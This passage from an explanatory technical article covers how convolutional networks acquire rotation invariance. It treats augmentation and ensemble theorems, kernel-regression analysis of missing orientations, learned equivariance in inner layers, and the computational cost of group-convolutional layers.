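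A single network may be unable to compute f̄, which combines |G| runs of a network of the same size. Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is convex in the predictions but not in the weights, so gradient descent can settle on weights whose predictions still vary with orientation. The augmented loss also covers only the training images, so a network could be perfectly invariant on all of their orbits and still respond differently to rotated copies of a new image.

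Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, note that researchers have proved data augmentation equivalent to built-in symmetry for some simplified models, including networks made only of linear layers. For a single network with the usual nonlinear layers, Nordenfors and Flinth know of only local guarantees.

### Exact equivariance in very wide networks

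Stronger results exist for deep ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if every network trains on all rotated copies of the training images. The equivariance holds throughout training and for every input, including images unlike the training data.

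Their proof uses the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), which measures how much a training step on image x′ changes the output for image x. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays fixed during training. With training images X, labels Y and learning rate η, the ensemble's prediction after time t is

μ_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−η Θ(X, X) t)) Y

This is a weighted sum of the training labels. For fully connected networks, rotating both images leaves the kernel unchanged, so Θ(gx, x′) = Θ(x, g⁻¹x′). Rotating the test image is therefore like rotating the whole training set the other way. But the augmented set contains every rotated copy with the same label, so rotating it only reorders the examples and leaves the sum unchanged. For convolutional networks, the kernel also has positions that rotate, and Gerken and Kessel extend the proof to cover this case.

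The proof applies to squared-error loss, finite groups and a training set that stays the same in each pass, so it doesn't cover the common practice of drawing new random rotations for every pass. The average over finitely many networks is only an estimate, and halving its error takes about four times as many networks. For continuous rotation, the remaining error is at most proportional to the gap between the angles used in training.

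### The same result for networks of ordinary size

Nordenfors and Flinth removed the need for infinite width and allowed random augmentation. Their argument uses a whole-network version of Cohen and Welling's rule for rotated filters. A classifier with weights w satisfies f_w(gx) = f_v(x), where v is w with its filters rotated by g⁻¹.

The augmented loss averages over every rotation of the images, which is equivalent to averaging over every rotation of the filters. Rotating a network's weights therefore leaves the loss unchanged. If two networks start with weights that are rotated versions of each other, gradient descent keeps them that way throughout training. Standard random initialisation is equally likely to produce either start, so training is equally likely to produce either final network. One network's response to the upright image is the other's response to a rotated one, so their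 rotation errors cancel when outputs are averaged over random initialisations.

The architecture must allow every rotated version of its filters, as a full 3-by-3 grid does. The argument would not hold for layers that treat the edges of an image unevenly, like the one in the first section that failed on a 32-pixel image.

The theorem holds even before training, because an infinite ensemble of untrained networks is also equivariant. Augmentation preserves this symmetry while the networks learn the task, whereas training on upright images alone would generally break it.

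### Why individual networks can fail

An example with one weight shows how the average of several networks can be symmetric when none of them is. Suppose the loss is (w² − 1)² and rotation changes the sign of w. The loss is the same for w and −w, and the only symmetric network has w = 0. Gradient descent ends at 1 if it starts from w = 0.1, and at −1 if it starts from w = −0.1. Each network becomes less symmetric during training, but half end at each value, so their average responds the same way to an image and its rotated copy.

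This is also why the augmentation must be full, meaning that training uses all the group's rotations equally often. If training used only rotations by 0 and 90 degrees, rotating the training set by another 90 degrees would produce a different set, with images at 90 and 180 degrees, so the loss would no longer be the same for w and its rotated versions. Training on the four quarter-turns guarantees equivariance only to quarter-turns. Nordenfors and Flinth's theorem doesn't require every image to appear in every orientation, as long as training draws each rotation with equal probability.

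### How close real ensembles get

Gerken and Kessel first tested their result on a small physics problem, predicting the energy of a 5-by-5 grid of magnetic spins. Quarter-turns don't change this energy. On random inputs far outside the training data, the predictions of the largest ensembles of the widest networks varied across the four orientations by about 0.8 per cent of a typical energy, compared with 82 per cent for individual members.

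They then trained CNNs on Fashion-MNIST clothing, with every image in 4, 8 or 16 orientations, and tested them on handwritten digits. The networks could only label a digit as a type of clothing, so no answer could be correct. The test measured whether they gave the same label when the digit was rotated. The table shows the share of rotated copies that received the same label as the upright digit, converted from the reported averages.

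| Method | 4 orientations | 8 orientations | 16 orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation without an ensemble | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Augmentation with an ensemble of 100 | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| Equivariant network | 100% | 96% | 94% |

The equivariant network was exact only for quarter-turns, and Gerken and Kessel attribute its other errors to interpolation. Interpolation also weakens the ensemble guarantee, because two blurred 45-degree turns don't exactly equal one unblurred 90-degree turn. In a separate test at random angles, the predicted label of the ensemble trained on 16 orientations stayed the same for over 90 per cent of rotations.

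Nordenfors and Flinth trained 1,000 small CNNs on MNIST with random quarter-turns. The ensemble gave 99 per cent of digits the same label after rotation as before, and did the same for 96 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs, which it had never trained on. With filters that had extra entries at only some corners, which break the theorem's condition, the figures were 97 and 89 per cent. These ensembles started without the required symmetry but became more invariant during training, which the theorem doesn't explain. They suggest that augmentation may pull networks towards a symmetric distribution as well as keeping them there, but they haven't proved it.

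Training an ensemble takes a lot of compute if invariance is the only goal. Averaging one network's outputs over the four quarter-turns of an image makes the result exactly invariant to those turns, and requires only one training run. Ensembles make more sense for people who already train several networks to estimate how uncertain a prediction is.

### Bayesian networks

Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, looked for a similar effect in a single training run. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight, typically described by a mean and a spread, instead of a single value. To make a prediction, it draws many sets of weights and averages the resulting outputs.

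Dong and colleagues proved that if this distribution starts symmetric, gradient descent on fully augmented data keeps it symmetric, and the exact average prediction stays equivariant. The proof covers finite groups and assumes a symmetric prior, which is the distribution that training pulls the weights towards. The starting condition is stricter than for an ensemble, which only needs its random starting weights to be symmetric on average. Here the initial means and spreads must themselves be symmetric, and randomly chosen ones won't be.

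The experiments used 5,000 Fashion-MNIST images, each in four orientations. A network with a random start reached 79.0 per cent accuracy, and 92.7 per cent of its predictions matched the most common label across the same image's four orientations. The best method first trained a network with a quarter as many channels, then filled the full network with rotated copies of the learned filters. Making this change after 20 passes through the data raised accuracy to 80.4 per cent and agreement to 96.6 per cent.

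Agreement still wasn't perfect, partly because only a finite number of weight sets can be drawn. The training method also matters. AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent, scales the step for each weight separately, which breaks the symmetry of the updates. With AdamW, making the network symmetric earlier in training left it less equivariant at the end.

### Where invariance appears inside a CNN

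These theorems concern outputs, so they don't show how a single trained network handles rotation. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, developed an early method for finding out. For each layer, they fitted a simple mathematical map from the features of an image to the features of its transformed copy. The closer the map came to leaving the features unchanged, the more invariant the layer. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* criticises this method as hard to interpret and notes that it needs a separate optimisation.

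Kvinge and colleagues tested the networks they had trained on rotated digits by rotating the input in steps of 45 degrees and checking whether each feature map rotated in the same way. In the ten ordinary CNNs, this equivariance barely changed during training in any of the six convolutional blocks, but the final features and the outputs became more invariant. They conclude that ordinary CNNs achieve invariance mainly in their final layers. The layer-retraining experiment by Quiroga and colleagues, in which the later layers mattered most, is consistent with this conclusion.

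A network can be invariant even if its layers aren't equivariant. Kvinge and colleagues give an example in which the symmetry swaps two numbers. One layer turns (x, y) into (2x, y), and the next turns (a, b) into (a + 2b)/4. Each layer weights its two inputs differently, but together they compute (x + y)/2, which stays the same when x and y are swapped.

Their main measurement compares each feature map only with itself, so it would miss a layer that has rotated copies of a filter, like the four edge filters in the first section. Kvinge and colleagues looked for such copies in AlexNet, an older and larger CNN, after training it on MNIST. For randomly chosen filter slices, they searched the other filters in the layer for the closest match at any quarter-turn. In this check, which they call preliminary, training with augmentation didn't bring the matches closer.

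### Rotated copies of filters

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, did find that networks learn many transformed copies of the same feature, including rotated ones, and that the weights connecting them are symmetric too. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with no built-in treatment of rotation. Motyka (2022), in *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, points out that their examples came from among thousands of features, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is across the network.

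Motyka's thesis and the later paper by Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measure learned equivariance by rotating the input and comparing each resulting feature map with rotated versions of all the original maps in that layer, keeping the best match. This detects rotated copies that Kvinge and colleagues' main measurement would miss.

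One study trained a seven-layer CNN with 20 maps per layer on the digits 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9, repeating each experiment three times. It used upright digits in one version, randomly applied quarter-turns but kept the digit labels in another, and required the network to identify both the digit and its rotation in a third. In the early and middle layers, the best match among all maps was much better than the match with the same map, which suggests that the network had learned rotated copies. But part of the difference comes from the method, because the best of 20 matches will usually beat any particular one by chance.

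Scores were similar for all three versions of the data until the late layers. The early layers had apparently learned rotated features even from upright digits, probably because their strokes already run in many directions. Rotating the training images mainly affected the layers near the output, after global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average value. A map that only rotates therefore keeps the same average. If the response moves to another map, the final layer can still give the same answer by weighting the rotated copies equally.

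These findings conflict less than they appear to. Kvinge et al. and Bruintjes et al. both found that augmentation did little to make early layers more equivariant. They differ on whether those layers contain rotated copies in the first place. The AlexNet check compared filter weights, while Bruintjes et al. compared patterns in the layers' outputs, which can be similar even if the weights aren't close copies.

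Large ImageNet models also don't need equivariant inner layers to make invariant predictions. Of the six models Motyka tested, Inception v3 had the most rotation equivariance in its inner layers but the least rotation invariance at the output. A vision transformer and two EfficientNet CNNs had little equivariance in their inner layers but the most invariance at the output. Six models of different designs are too few to show that one property causes the other.

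### Small rotations have a different effect

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) found in *SEIS* that augmentation changed the inner layers too. Their equivariance score measures how well a linear formula can relate a layer's features for an image to those for its transformed copy. It is high if the information survives, even if rearranged. Their invariance score also requires the spatial patterns in the features to line up without rearrangement. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

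When ResNet-18, a common CNN, was trained on CIFAR-100 photographs, its early layers scored about 0.95 for equivariance and 0.11 for invariance. Deeper layers became less equivariant and more invariant. Augmentation raised both scores in the deepest layer, from about 0.45 to 0.62 for equivariance and from 0.28 to 0.41 for invariance.

A network trained for segmentation followed the same pattern in its first half, which condenses the image. In the second half, which rebuilds a full-size map of labels, augmentation mainly increased equivariance, raising the score in one early layer from 0.44 to 0.63. This fits the task, since segmentation needs equivariance.

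However, the transformations in these experiments combined rotations of at most 15 degrees with small shifts and changes in size. Bruintjes and colleagues found that randomly cropping training images, which shifts their content, increased equivariance to shifts in the middle layers. So the improvement Lin and colleagues measured could come partly from shifts. Their scores don't contradict the finding that training with quarter-turns leaves early and middle layers largely unchanged. Testing the same network separately on shifts, small rotations and quarter-turns would show how much each contributes.

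### Learned invariance on unfamiliar images

The augmented loss covers only the training images, so learned invariance may weaken on other kinds of image. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) tested this with five-layer fully connected networks trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, excluding 9s, with random quarter-turns.

One network used augmentation alone, another had built-in invariance, and a third used augmentation plus a penalty on differences between its raw scores for an image and for its rotated copy. The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected each decision, rotated the maps back to the same orientation, and compared them. A similarity of 1 means the network relied on the same parts of the digit each time.

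| Network | Accuracy | Difference in raw scores | Similarity of important pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation with penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The augmented network was almost as accurate as the invariant one, but it relied on different parts of a digit in different orientations. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that it had learned separate features for each orientation. The difference of 98.6 is harder to interpret because it depends on the scale of the raw scores. The outputs for rotated copies were fairly close after conversion to probabilities.

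When Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing, the augmented network's invariance deteriorated quickly, even with a little blending. The built-in invariance and the invariance learned with the penalty both held. But the penalty lowered accuracy by six percentage points. They found that it made the network less sensitive to all changes, including those that help to tell digits apart.

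CNNs seem to keep more of their invariance, although the experiments aren't directly comparable. Kvinge and colleagues tested their CNNs on noisy and blurred digits, unfamiliar characters and photographs. Relative to the usual distance between images, the final features of the augmented CNNs were much more invariant than those of untrained CNNs, and only slightly less invariant than those of the equivariant networks. In Gerken and Kessel's test, individual CNNs trained on images of clothing still gave about 80 per cent of rotated digits the same label as the upright version.

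## Does learned invariance extend to orientations missing from the training data?

Learned invariance extends only a short way beyond the orientations in the training data. An ordinary CNN usually classifies images correctly at an angle between two closely spaced training angles, but its accuracy falls as the gap between them widens. The drop occurs even if every other class appears at every angle, so the network could in principle learn that rotation never changes a label.

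Rotated MNIST can't reveal this weakness because its training images cover all angles. Researchers have to remove some angles from the training set to test for it.

### Gaps between training angles

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared methods for generalizing to new conditions, using MNIST digits rotated to six angles from 0 to 75 degrees. Each network was trained on five of the angles and tested on the sixth. With ordinary training, accuracy was about 99 per cent when the missing angle lay between two training angles, but lower when it was at either end of the range: 95.6 per cent at 0 degrees and 96.7 per cent at 75.

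Each missing angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, but those at the two ends of the range had training angles on only one side. This raised the error from about 1 per cent to 3 or 4 per cent. Eight alternative training methods made little difference, with errors between 3.1 and 4.5 per cent at the two ends.

Performance drops more when the training data omits a wider range of orientations. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) trained a baseline model on images rotated by up to 60 degrees either side of upright. The model scored 71.3 within that range and 52.3 on images rotated by 120 to 240 degrees.

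In both tests, every class lacked the same angles, so the training data gave no evidence about whether rotating an image to those angles changes its label. A fairer test of whether a network can learn rotation in general would include that evidence.

### One digit without its upright pose

Perin and Deny (2024) tested this in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*. They rotated every MNIST digit to N equally spaced angles, then removed the upright images of one digit, such as 5, from the training data. With eight angles, the training set contained 5s at 45, 90, 135 degrees and so on, but none at 0. The other nine digits appeared at all eight angles.

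They trained three small networks: a fully connected network, a CNN and a vision transformer. They tested the networks on images drawn from the same mix of digits and angles as the training data, and on a second set containing only the missing upright digits. They repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class.

With eight angles, all three networks did about as well on the ordinary test images as on the training images, but considerably worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data, instead of the usual 20, didn't help. Perin and Deny tried this because some networks "grok" a task, meaning they suddenly start to generalise long after fitting their training data.

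Unfamiliar handwriting can't explain the failure, because the training set contained most of the same handwritten 5s in the other seven poses. The labels may have worsened the failure. Every upright image in the training set belonged to another digit, so training did not discourage the network from assigning all upright images to the other nine classes.

As Perin and Deny increased the number of angles from 2 to 64, accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually for all three networks until they generalised successfully. The nearest training images of the incomplete digit are 45 degrees from upright with 8 angles and less than 6 degrees away with 64.

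The failure is consistent with Gerken and Kessel's theorem about large ensembles, because the theorem requires every training image in every orientation, and removing the upright 5s breaks this condition.

### Training as kernel regression

Perin and Deny explain their result with the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) from the previous section, which acts as a measure of similarity between images. If an infinitely wide network trains until it fits its labels exactly, the earlier prediction formula simplifies to kernel regression:

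μ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y

The prediction for a new image x depends only on how similar x is to the training images X, how similar those images are to one another, and their labels Y.

The simplest version of the problem has one handwritten digit from each of two classes, A and B. Each digit appears at N angles, with the label +1 for A and −1 for B. Perin and Deny list the images alternately as A₀, B₀, A₁, B₁ and so on, where the number counts rotations. The similarities between all pairs of images form a table called the Gram matrix. With only two angles, upright and upside down, it looks like this:

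```
       A0   B0   A1   B1
A0     1    b    a    b
B0     b    1    b    a
A1     a    b    1    b
B1     b    a    b    1
```

The value a is the similarity between a digit and its upside-down copy, and b is the similarity between images of different classes. The matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

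Rotation produces the pattern because of how a fully connected network compares images. If all the images have the same overall brightness, the network's kernel for any two of them depends only on their dot product, which multiplies matching pixels and adds the results. Rotating both images by the same angle moves matching pixels together, so the dot product doesn't change. The similarity between two rotated copies of a digit therefore depends only on the angle between them.

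The entries for two different digits need an extra assumption, because the matrix is exactly circulant only if each image of A is equally similar to the images of B on either side of it in the list. Real digits don't satisfy this, so Perin and Deny replace the entries along each diagonal with their average. They admit they can't justify this step in advance, but they check the results against exact calculations.

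### The error on a missing image

An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves that run around the list of images. The slowest wave is constant, and the fastest changes sign at every step, giving the sequence of labels: +1, −1, +1, −1. We call the fastest wave's eigenvalue λ_N.

Suppose that one image is missing and kernel regression predicts its label from all the others. Perin and Deny's Proposition 4 gives the error:

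ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩

The angle brackets mean the average over all 2N eigenvalues. If the correct label is +1, the prediction is 1 − ε. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error above 1 gives the prediction the wrong sign, which misclassifies the image.

The formula follows in three steps from a standard identity for kernel regression. Let K be the Gram matrix of all the images, including the missing one, and let y be the list of their labels.

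1. The correct label of image i minus its prediction from the other images is (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.
2. The list y is the fastest wave, so multiplying it by K⁻¹ just divides it by λ_N.
3. K is circulant, so every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ equals the average of the inverse eigenvalues.

Dividing the result of step 2 by the result of step 3 gives ε times the correct label.

### A worked example

The four-image matrix above has the eigenvalues 1 + a + 2b, 1 − a (twice) and 1 + a − 2b, which is λ_N. Suppose A₀ is missing, a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, so an upright A resembles a B more than it resembles its own upside-down copy. Perin and Deny point out that this can happen with real digits, since an upside-down 4 might look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

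The eigenvalues are then 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Their inverses are about 0.45, 1.25, 1.25 and 5, which average 1.99. The error is 5 / 1.99 = 2.51, so the prediction is −1.51 and the image is classified as B.

In the training images, B₀ and B₁ have the same label, so turning a B upside down doesn't change its class. A person might correctly guess that the same is true of A, and therefore that A₁ has the label +1. But kernel regression has no mechanism for applying what it learns about B to A.

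The next table shows what happens for other values of a and b.

| Situation | a | b | Error | Prediction (correct answer: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| Classes less alike | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Rotated copies more alike | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Rotated copies identical to the network | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Making the classes less alike raises λ_N, which lowers the numerator, 1/λ_N. Making the rotated copies more alike lowers the eigenvalue 1 − a, which raises the denominator, the average inverse eigenvalue. The example has only two angles, so a larger a represents the smaller steps between images in a training set with many angles.

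The last row is the limit as a approaches 1, where one inverse eigenvalue grows without bound and the error falls to zero. It describes a network with built-in invariance, for which the missing image is the same as one it trained on.

### Why success depends on nearby angles

According to the theory, a network can succeed on a missing pose if the classes are well separated and their orbits are dense, meaning that neighbouring rotated copies are similar. Perin and Deny examined both properties in actual digits. For fully connected networks, λ_N rose roughly in line with the distance between the average images of the two orbits. The average inverse eigenvalue rose with orbit density, measured as the inverse of the orbit's radius in pixel space. A digit like 0 has a small radius because it barely changes when rotated.

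Both conditions concern how close images are to each other, not whether the network has learned that rotation preserves labels. If a network trained without upright 5s labels one correctly, the likely reason is that its training data included 5s tilted slightly to either side, which look much like an upright one.

The gradual improvement fits this explanation. If a network had learned a general rule about rotation from the nine complete digits, it could have applied the rule to the tenth after seeing it at only a few angles. Perin and Deny found no number of angles at which accuracy jumped, either in the theory or in trained networks.

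The tendency toward simple solutions that researchers have often found in neural networks doesn't necessarily produce rotational invariance, even though "rotation doesn't matter" sounds like a simple rule. Perin and Deny note that this research usually defines simplicity as smoothness, meaning that similar inputs get similar outputs. Two copies of a digit 90 degrees apart can be very different inputs, so a smooth function need not give them similar outputs.

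The theory also covers shifts, where it shows that generalisation depends heavily on a CNN's last layers. Perin and Deny tested infinitely wide CNNs on digits shifted sideways, with one position missing from the training data. A CNN that averaged each feature map at the end (global average pooling) made no error, while one that ended in a fully connected layer generalised poorly. The second CNN's convolutional layer was equivariant to shifts by construction, but its fully connected layer had a separate weight for every position and so didn't turn this equivariance into invariance.

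### How well the theory describes trained networks

An infinitely wide network with a fixed kernel is an idealisation. A real network's kernel changes during training, sometimes quickly, and this change is one way networks learn useful features. A theory that assumes a fixed kernel could miss a mechanism for learning symmetry.

Perin and Deny compared their formula with more realistic cases. On pairs of digits at eight angles, it closely matched exact calculations for infinitely wide fully connected networks with one and five hidden layers, and for a CNN with a fully connected last layer. It also roughly matched the errors of a trained network of ordinary width. When they extended the method to all ten digits, with 13 handwritten examples of each, the predicted accuracy rose with the number of angles, similarly to that of a trained fully connected network.

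This is good evidence for small networks trained on digits in the usual way. Perin and Deny say they can't rule out different behaviour in deeper networks, with other starting weights, or on photographs such as those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also cite Jacot and colleagues (2025), who found that deep networks with changing kernels learned a symmetry from data. That was a different kind of symmetry, in which the label depends on only a few combinations of the inputs, so the result doesn't show that such networks can learn rotational invariance.

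Global average pooling, which many image classifiers use, is a more important exception for CNNs. The CNN in the main experiment passed its feature maps to fully connected layers instead. Perin and Deny calculated that an infinitely wide CNN with pooling would have "remarkably low", though not zero, errors on pairs of rotated digits. These errors also no longer showed the usual link with class separation and orbit density in pixel space.

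Perin and Deny have no full explanation, but they suspect that the pooled CNN, which ignores where patterns lie, finds similar local patterns in all rotated copies of a digit. Consistent with this, a version whose filters didn't overlap, and so examined fewer patches, misclassified some pairs.

An ordinary CNN with pooling may therefore recover a missing pose better than the main experiment suggests, but the calculation used only two handwritten digits at a time. Repeating the ten-digit experiment with a trained CNN that uses pooling would show whether the advantage holds when classes contain thousands of different examples.

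### Common and rare classes

In practice, orientations are often missing because a class has too few images to cover them all. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, using Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They rotated each training image once by a random angle, then removed images so that the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5, out of 7,864 in total. They made 30 such datasets, shuffling which characters were common and which were rare.

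They measured invariance by comparing the class probabilities that a network gave to a test image with those it gave to a rotated copy. Their measure, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are always identical and grows as they differ more.

The CNNs were much less invariant on rare characters than on common ones. Five images at random angles leave gaps that average 72 degrees, so this result is consistent with Perin and Deny's account. Zhou and colleagues found the same trend when they varied background brightness and stroke thickness.

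A rare class has both fewer handwritten examples and fewer orientations than a common one. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues built datasets in which every class had the same number of original characters, and larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies of them. Invariance still fell as classes got smaller, so the main cause was the lack of varied transformations.

A common remedy for rare classes is to show their images more often during training, though repeating five images adds no new angles. The remedy improved invariance somewhat but didn't make it equal across classes.

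These results show that transfer between classes is incomplete, though some may still occur. Training another network on only the rare characters would show how much the common ones help. Perin and Deny's experiment has the same limitation, because they didn't report how well the networks perform when the other nine digits also lack some poses.

*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) reports more encouraging results for new classes. It used synthetic images to study transfer learning, in which a model trained on one set of objects is reused for another. It found that having the invariances the new task required mattered more than the number of training images, the architecture, or the relationship between the old and new classes. However, transfer learning usually includes some training on the new classes, whereas the networks in Perin and Deny's test had no labelled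 examples of the missing pose.

### Supplying the missing orientations

If engineers know that rotation doesn't affect the labels, the simplest solution is to apply rotation augmentation to every class. Even a rare character then appears at a new angle each time the network trains on it, so the network doesn't need to transfer anything between classes.

This is harder for variations that no simple formula describes. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate model, without class labels, to learn how images vary across the whole dataset, then used it to generate varied copies of the training images. For stroke thickness, this raised average per-class accuracy from 39.5 to 49.2 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for augmentation with the true transformation. They didn't try the method on rotation because they knew of no model of this type that had learned to rotate images.

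*LieAugmenter* (2025) trains a CNN together with a component that searches for transformations to use as augmentation, so nobody has to specify the symmetry in advance. In its tests, the CNN discovered rotational symmetry and performed well on images outside the training distribution. This is compatible with Perin and Deny's findings, because they studied ordinary training and found that it lacked a mechanism like this search.

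### Objects turned in three dimensions

All these experiments rotate a flat picture, which only rearranges its contents. Turning a chair in front of a camera also hides some surfaces and reveals others. A photograph of the front doesn't contain enough information to produce a picture of the back, so rotating the photograph can't supply the missing views. Perin and Deny note that equivariance to these rotations is also hard to build into a network, because they act on the object and not directly on the pixels.

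Three-dimensional rotation is also harder to cover with training images. At a spacing of about 6 degrees, 64 images cover a full turn in the picture plane, but covering every orientation in three dimensions takes roughly 80,000. Perin and Deny compare the problem to that of a child who has handled toys in every pose but has seen heavy furniture in only a few. Since ordinary networks fail to transfer even flat rotation from one class to another, Perin and Deny don't expect them to transfer three-dimensional rotation.

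Ollikka and colleagues (2025) found that people recognised objects in unusual poses better than leading image networks and most, but not all, vision-language models, which combine images and text. Image models have improved quickly since then, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones.

People may have an advantage over networks because they can take more time over a difficult view. In classic mental rotation experiments, the time people needed to compare two objects grew in proportion to the angle between them. Perin and Deny suggest that the brain uses this time to repeat some process, which the standard image networks they discuss can't do.

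Changing the training method may also help. Some methods train a network on pairs of images showing the same object before and after a transformation, so that it learns how the two are related. Perin and Deny report that networks trained this way can extend 3D rotation to new object classes to some degree.

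## How is rotation built into a network, and what does it cost?

Engineers build rotation into a CNN by applying every filter in several orientations and recording which orientation gave which response. The resulting group-convolutional network is equivariant before and throughout training. The main drawback is extra computation. A network built for quarter-turns does about four times as many multiplications as an ordinary CNN with the same number of weights. The network is also equivariant only to the rotations that the designer chose, and even the width of the image can break this equivariance.

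### Lifting the image

The first layer of Cohen and Welling's network stores an ordinary filter ψ and makes rotated copies of it. For C4 there are four copies, and they are exact, because a quarter-turn of a 3 by 3 grid only moves its nine numbers to new places. The layer slides all four copies over the image and keeps four feature maps, one per orientation. Researchers call this step lifting, since the output has an orientation coordinate that the image lacks:

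F(r, x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(R_r⁻¹(y − x))

Here f is the image, x is a position, and R_r is a rotation by r quarter-turns.

The four edge filters in the first section work like a lifting layer at a single position. They gave 3, 0, −3, 0 on the upright patch and 0, 3, 0, −3 on the turned one. When a whole image is turned, each filter's output map moves to the next place in the list and also rotates. An ordinary CNN may learn four such filters, but further training can stop them being exact rotations of one another. A lifting layer stores only one filter and generates the other three by rotating it, so the four always remain exact rotations.

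### Convolution over position and orientation

The second layer receives maps that have both a position and an orientation, so its filters need both too. Each filter has four slices, one for each relative orientation:

F′(r, x) = Σ_s Σ_y F(s, y) ψ(s − r, R_r⁻¹(y − x))

To make the copy for orientation r, the layer rotates every slice by r quarter-turns and shifts the slices r places along. Such a filter can detect a corner, which is an edge next to another edge at right angles to it, and its four copies detect the same corner in four orientations.

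The calculation is easy to follow at a single position, where only the orientations matter. Take four arbitrary weights: 2, 1, 0, 5. The output for orientation 0 is 3×2 + 0×1 − 3×0 + 0×5 = 6. For orientation 1 the weights move one place along to 5, 2, 1, 0, and the output is 3×5 − 3×1 = 12. The full results are:

```
first layer, upright patch       3    0   -3    0
first layer, turned patch        0    3    0   -3

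second layer, upright patch      6   12   -6  -12
second layer, turned patch     -12    6   12   -6
```

The second layer's outputs move one place along, just as its inputs did. The same would happen with any other four weights. An ordinary layer would have 16 independent weights connecting the four inputs to the four outputs, and most choices of those 16 would break this pattern.

### Why equivariance holds for any weights

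The general proof closely follows the one for shifts. Write h or g for a pose, meaning a position together with an orientation. Both formulas above then have the form Σ_h F(h) ψ(g⁻¹h), where g⁻¹h is pose h as seen from pose g. If u rotates the input, the value at h becomes the old F(u⁻¹h), and relabelling the sum gives

Σ_h F(u⁻¹h) ψ(g⁻¹h) = Σ_h F(h) ψ(g⁻¹uh) = Σ_h F(h) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h)

The last expression is the old output at u⁻¹g, which is the old output moved by u. Shifts worked in the first section because they leave the offset between two positions unchanged. Similarly, rotating two poses together leaves their relative pose unchanged. The proof holds for any ψ, so training can set its values freely.

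The relabelling does require u to map the grid of poses onto itself, as quarter-turns do on a square grid.

The layers between convolutions must also preserve the symmetry. ReLU, the usual nonlinearity, replaces each negative number with zero independently of the others, so it gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the numbers move. A bias, which is a constant added to a feature map, must be the same for all four orientations of a filter. If the edge layer added 1 to its first orientation only, the upright patch would give 4, 0, −3, 0 and the turned one 1, 3, 0, −3, so the maximum would change from 4 to 3. Luu and colleagues proved a similar rule for spiking units, whose leak and firing threshold must be the same across all the poses that rotation exchanges.

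### Pooling at the end

To classify an image, the network first takes the maximum over the four orientations at each position. This gives a map that rotates with the image, which is already what segmentation requires. The network then averages the map over positions to get numbers that don't change when the image rotates.

Cohen and Welling used rotated MNIST to test when to take the maximum over orientations. Their ordinary CNN had seven layers with 20 channels each and mislabelled 5.03 per cent of digits. They then replaced its convolutions with C4 convolutions and halved the number of filters, which kept the parameter count roughly the same. The error fell to 2.28 per cent when they took the maximum only at the end, and to 3.21 per cent when they took it after every layer. This supports their argument that early invariance discards information about how parts are arranged.

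The networks had equal numbers of parameters, but most of the C4 network's layers performed about four times as many multiplications, because ten filters in four orientations make 40 feature maps per layer instead of 20.

### The arithmetic of one layer

An ordinary layer with 3 by 3 filters and 64 channels in and out has 64 filters of 64 × 9 = 576 weights each, or 36,864 weights in total. The layer uses every weight once at each position, so it also does 36,864 multiplications per position.

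A C4 layer of the same width has 16 filters, each applied in four orientations. Each filter reads 16 × 4 channels, so it also has 576 weights, but the layer stores only 16 filters, or 9,216 weights. Because it uses all four rotated copies of each filter, it does the same 36,864 multiplications as the ordinary layer.

A C4 layer needs 32 filters to use the full 36,864 weights, since 32 × 32 × 4 × 9 = 36,864. Applying each filter in four orientations produces 128 channels. With 128 input channels as well, the layer does 128 × 128 × 9 = 147,456 multiplications at each position.

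| Layer | Channels | Stored weights | Multiplications per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 36,864 | 36,864 |
| C4, same width | 64 | 9,216 | 36,864 |
| C4, same number of weights | 128 | 36,864 | 147,456 |

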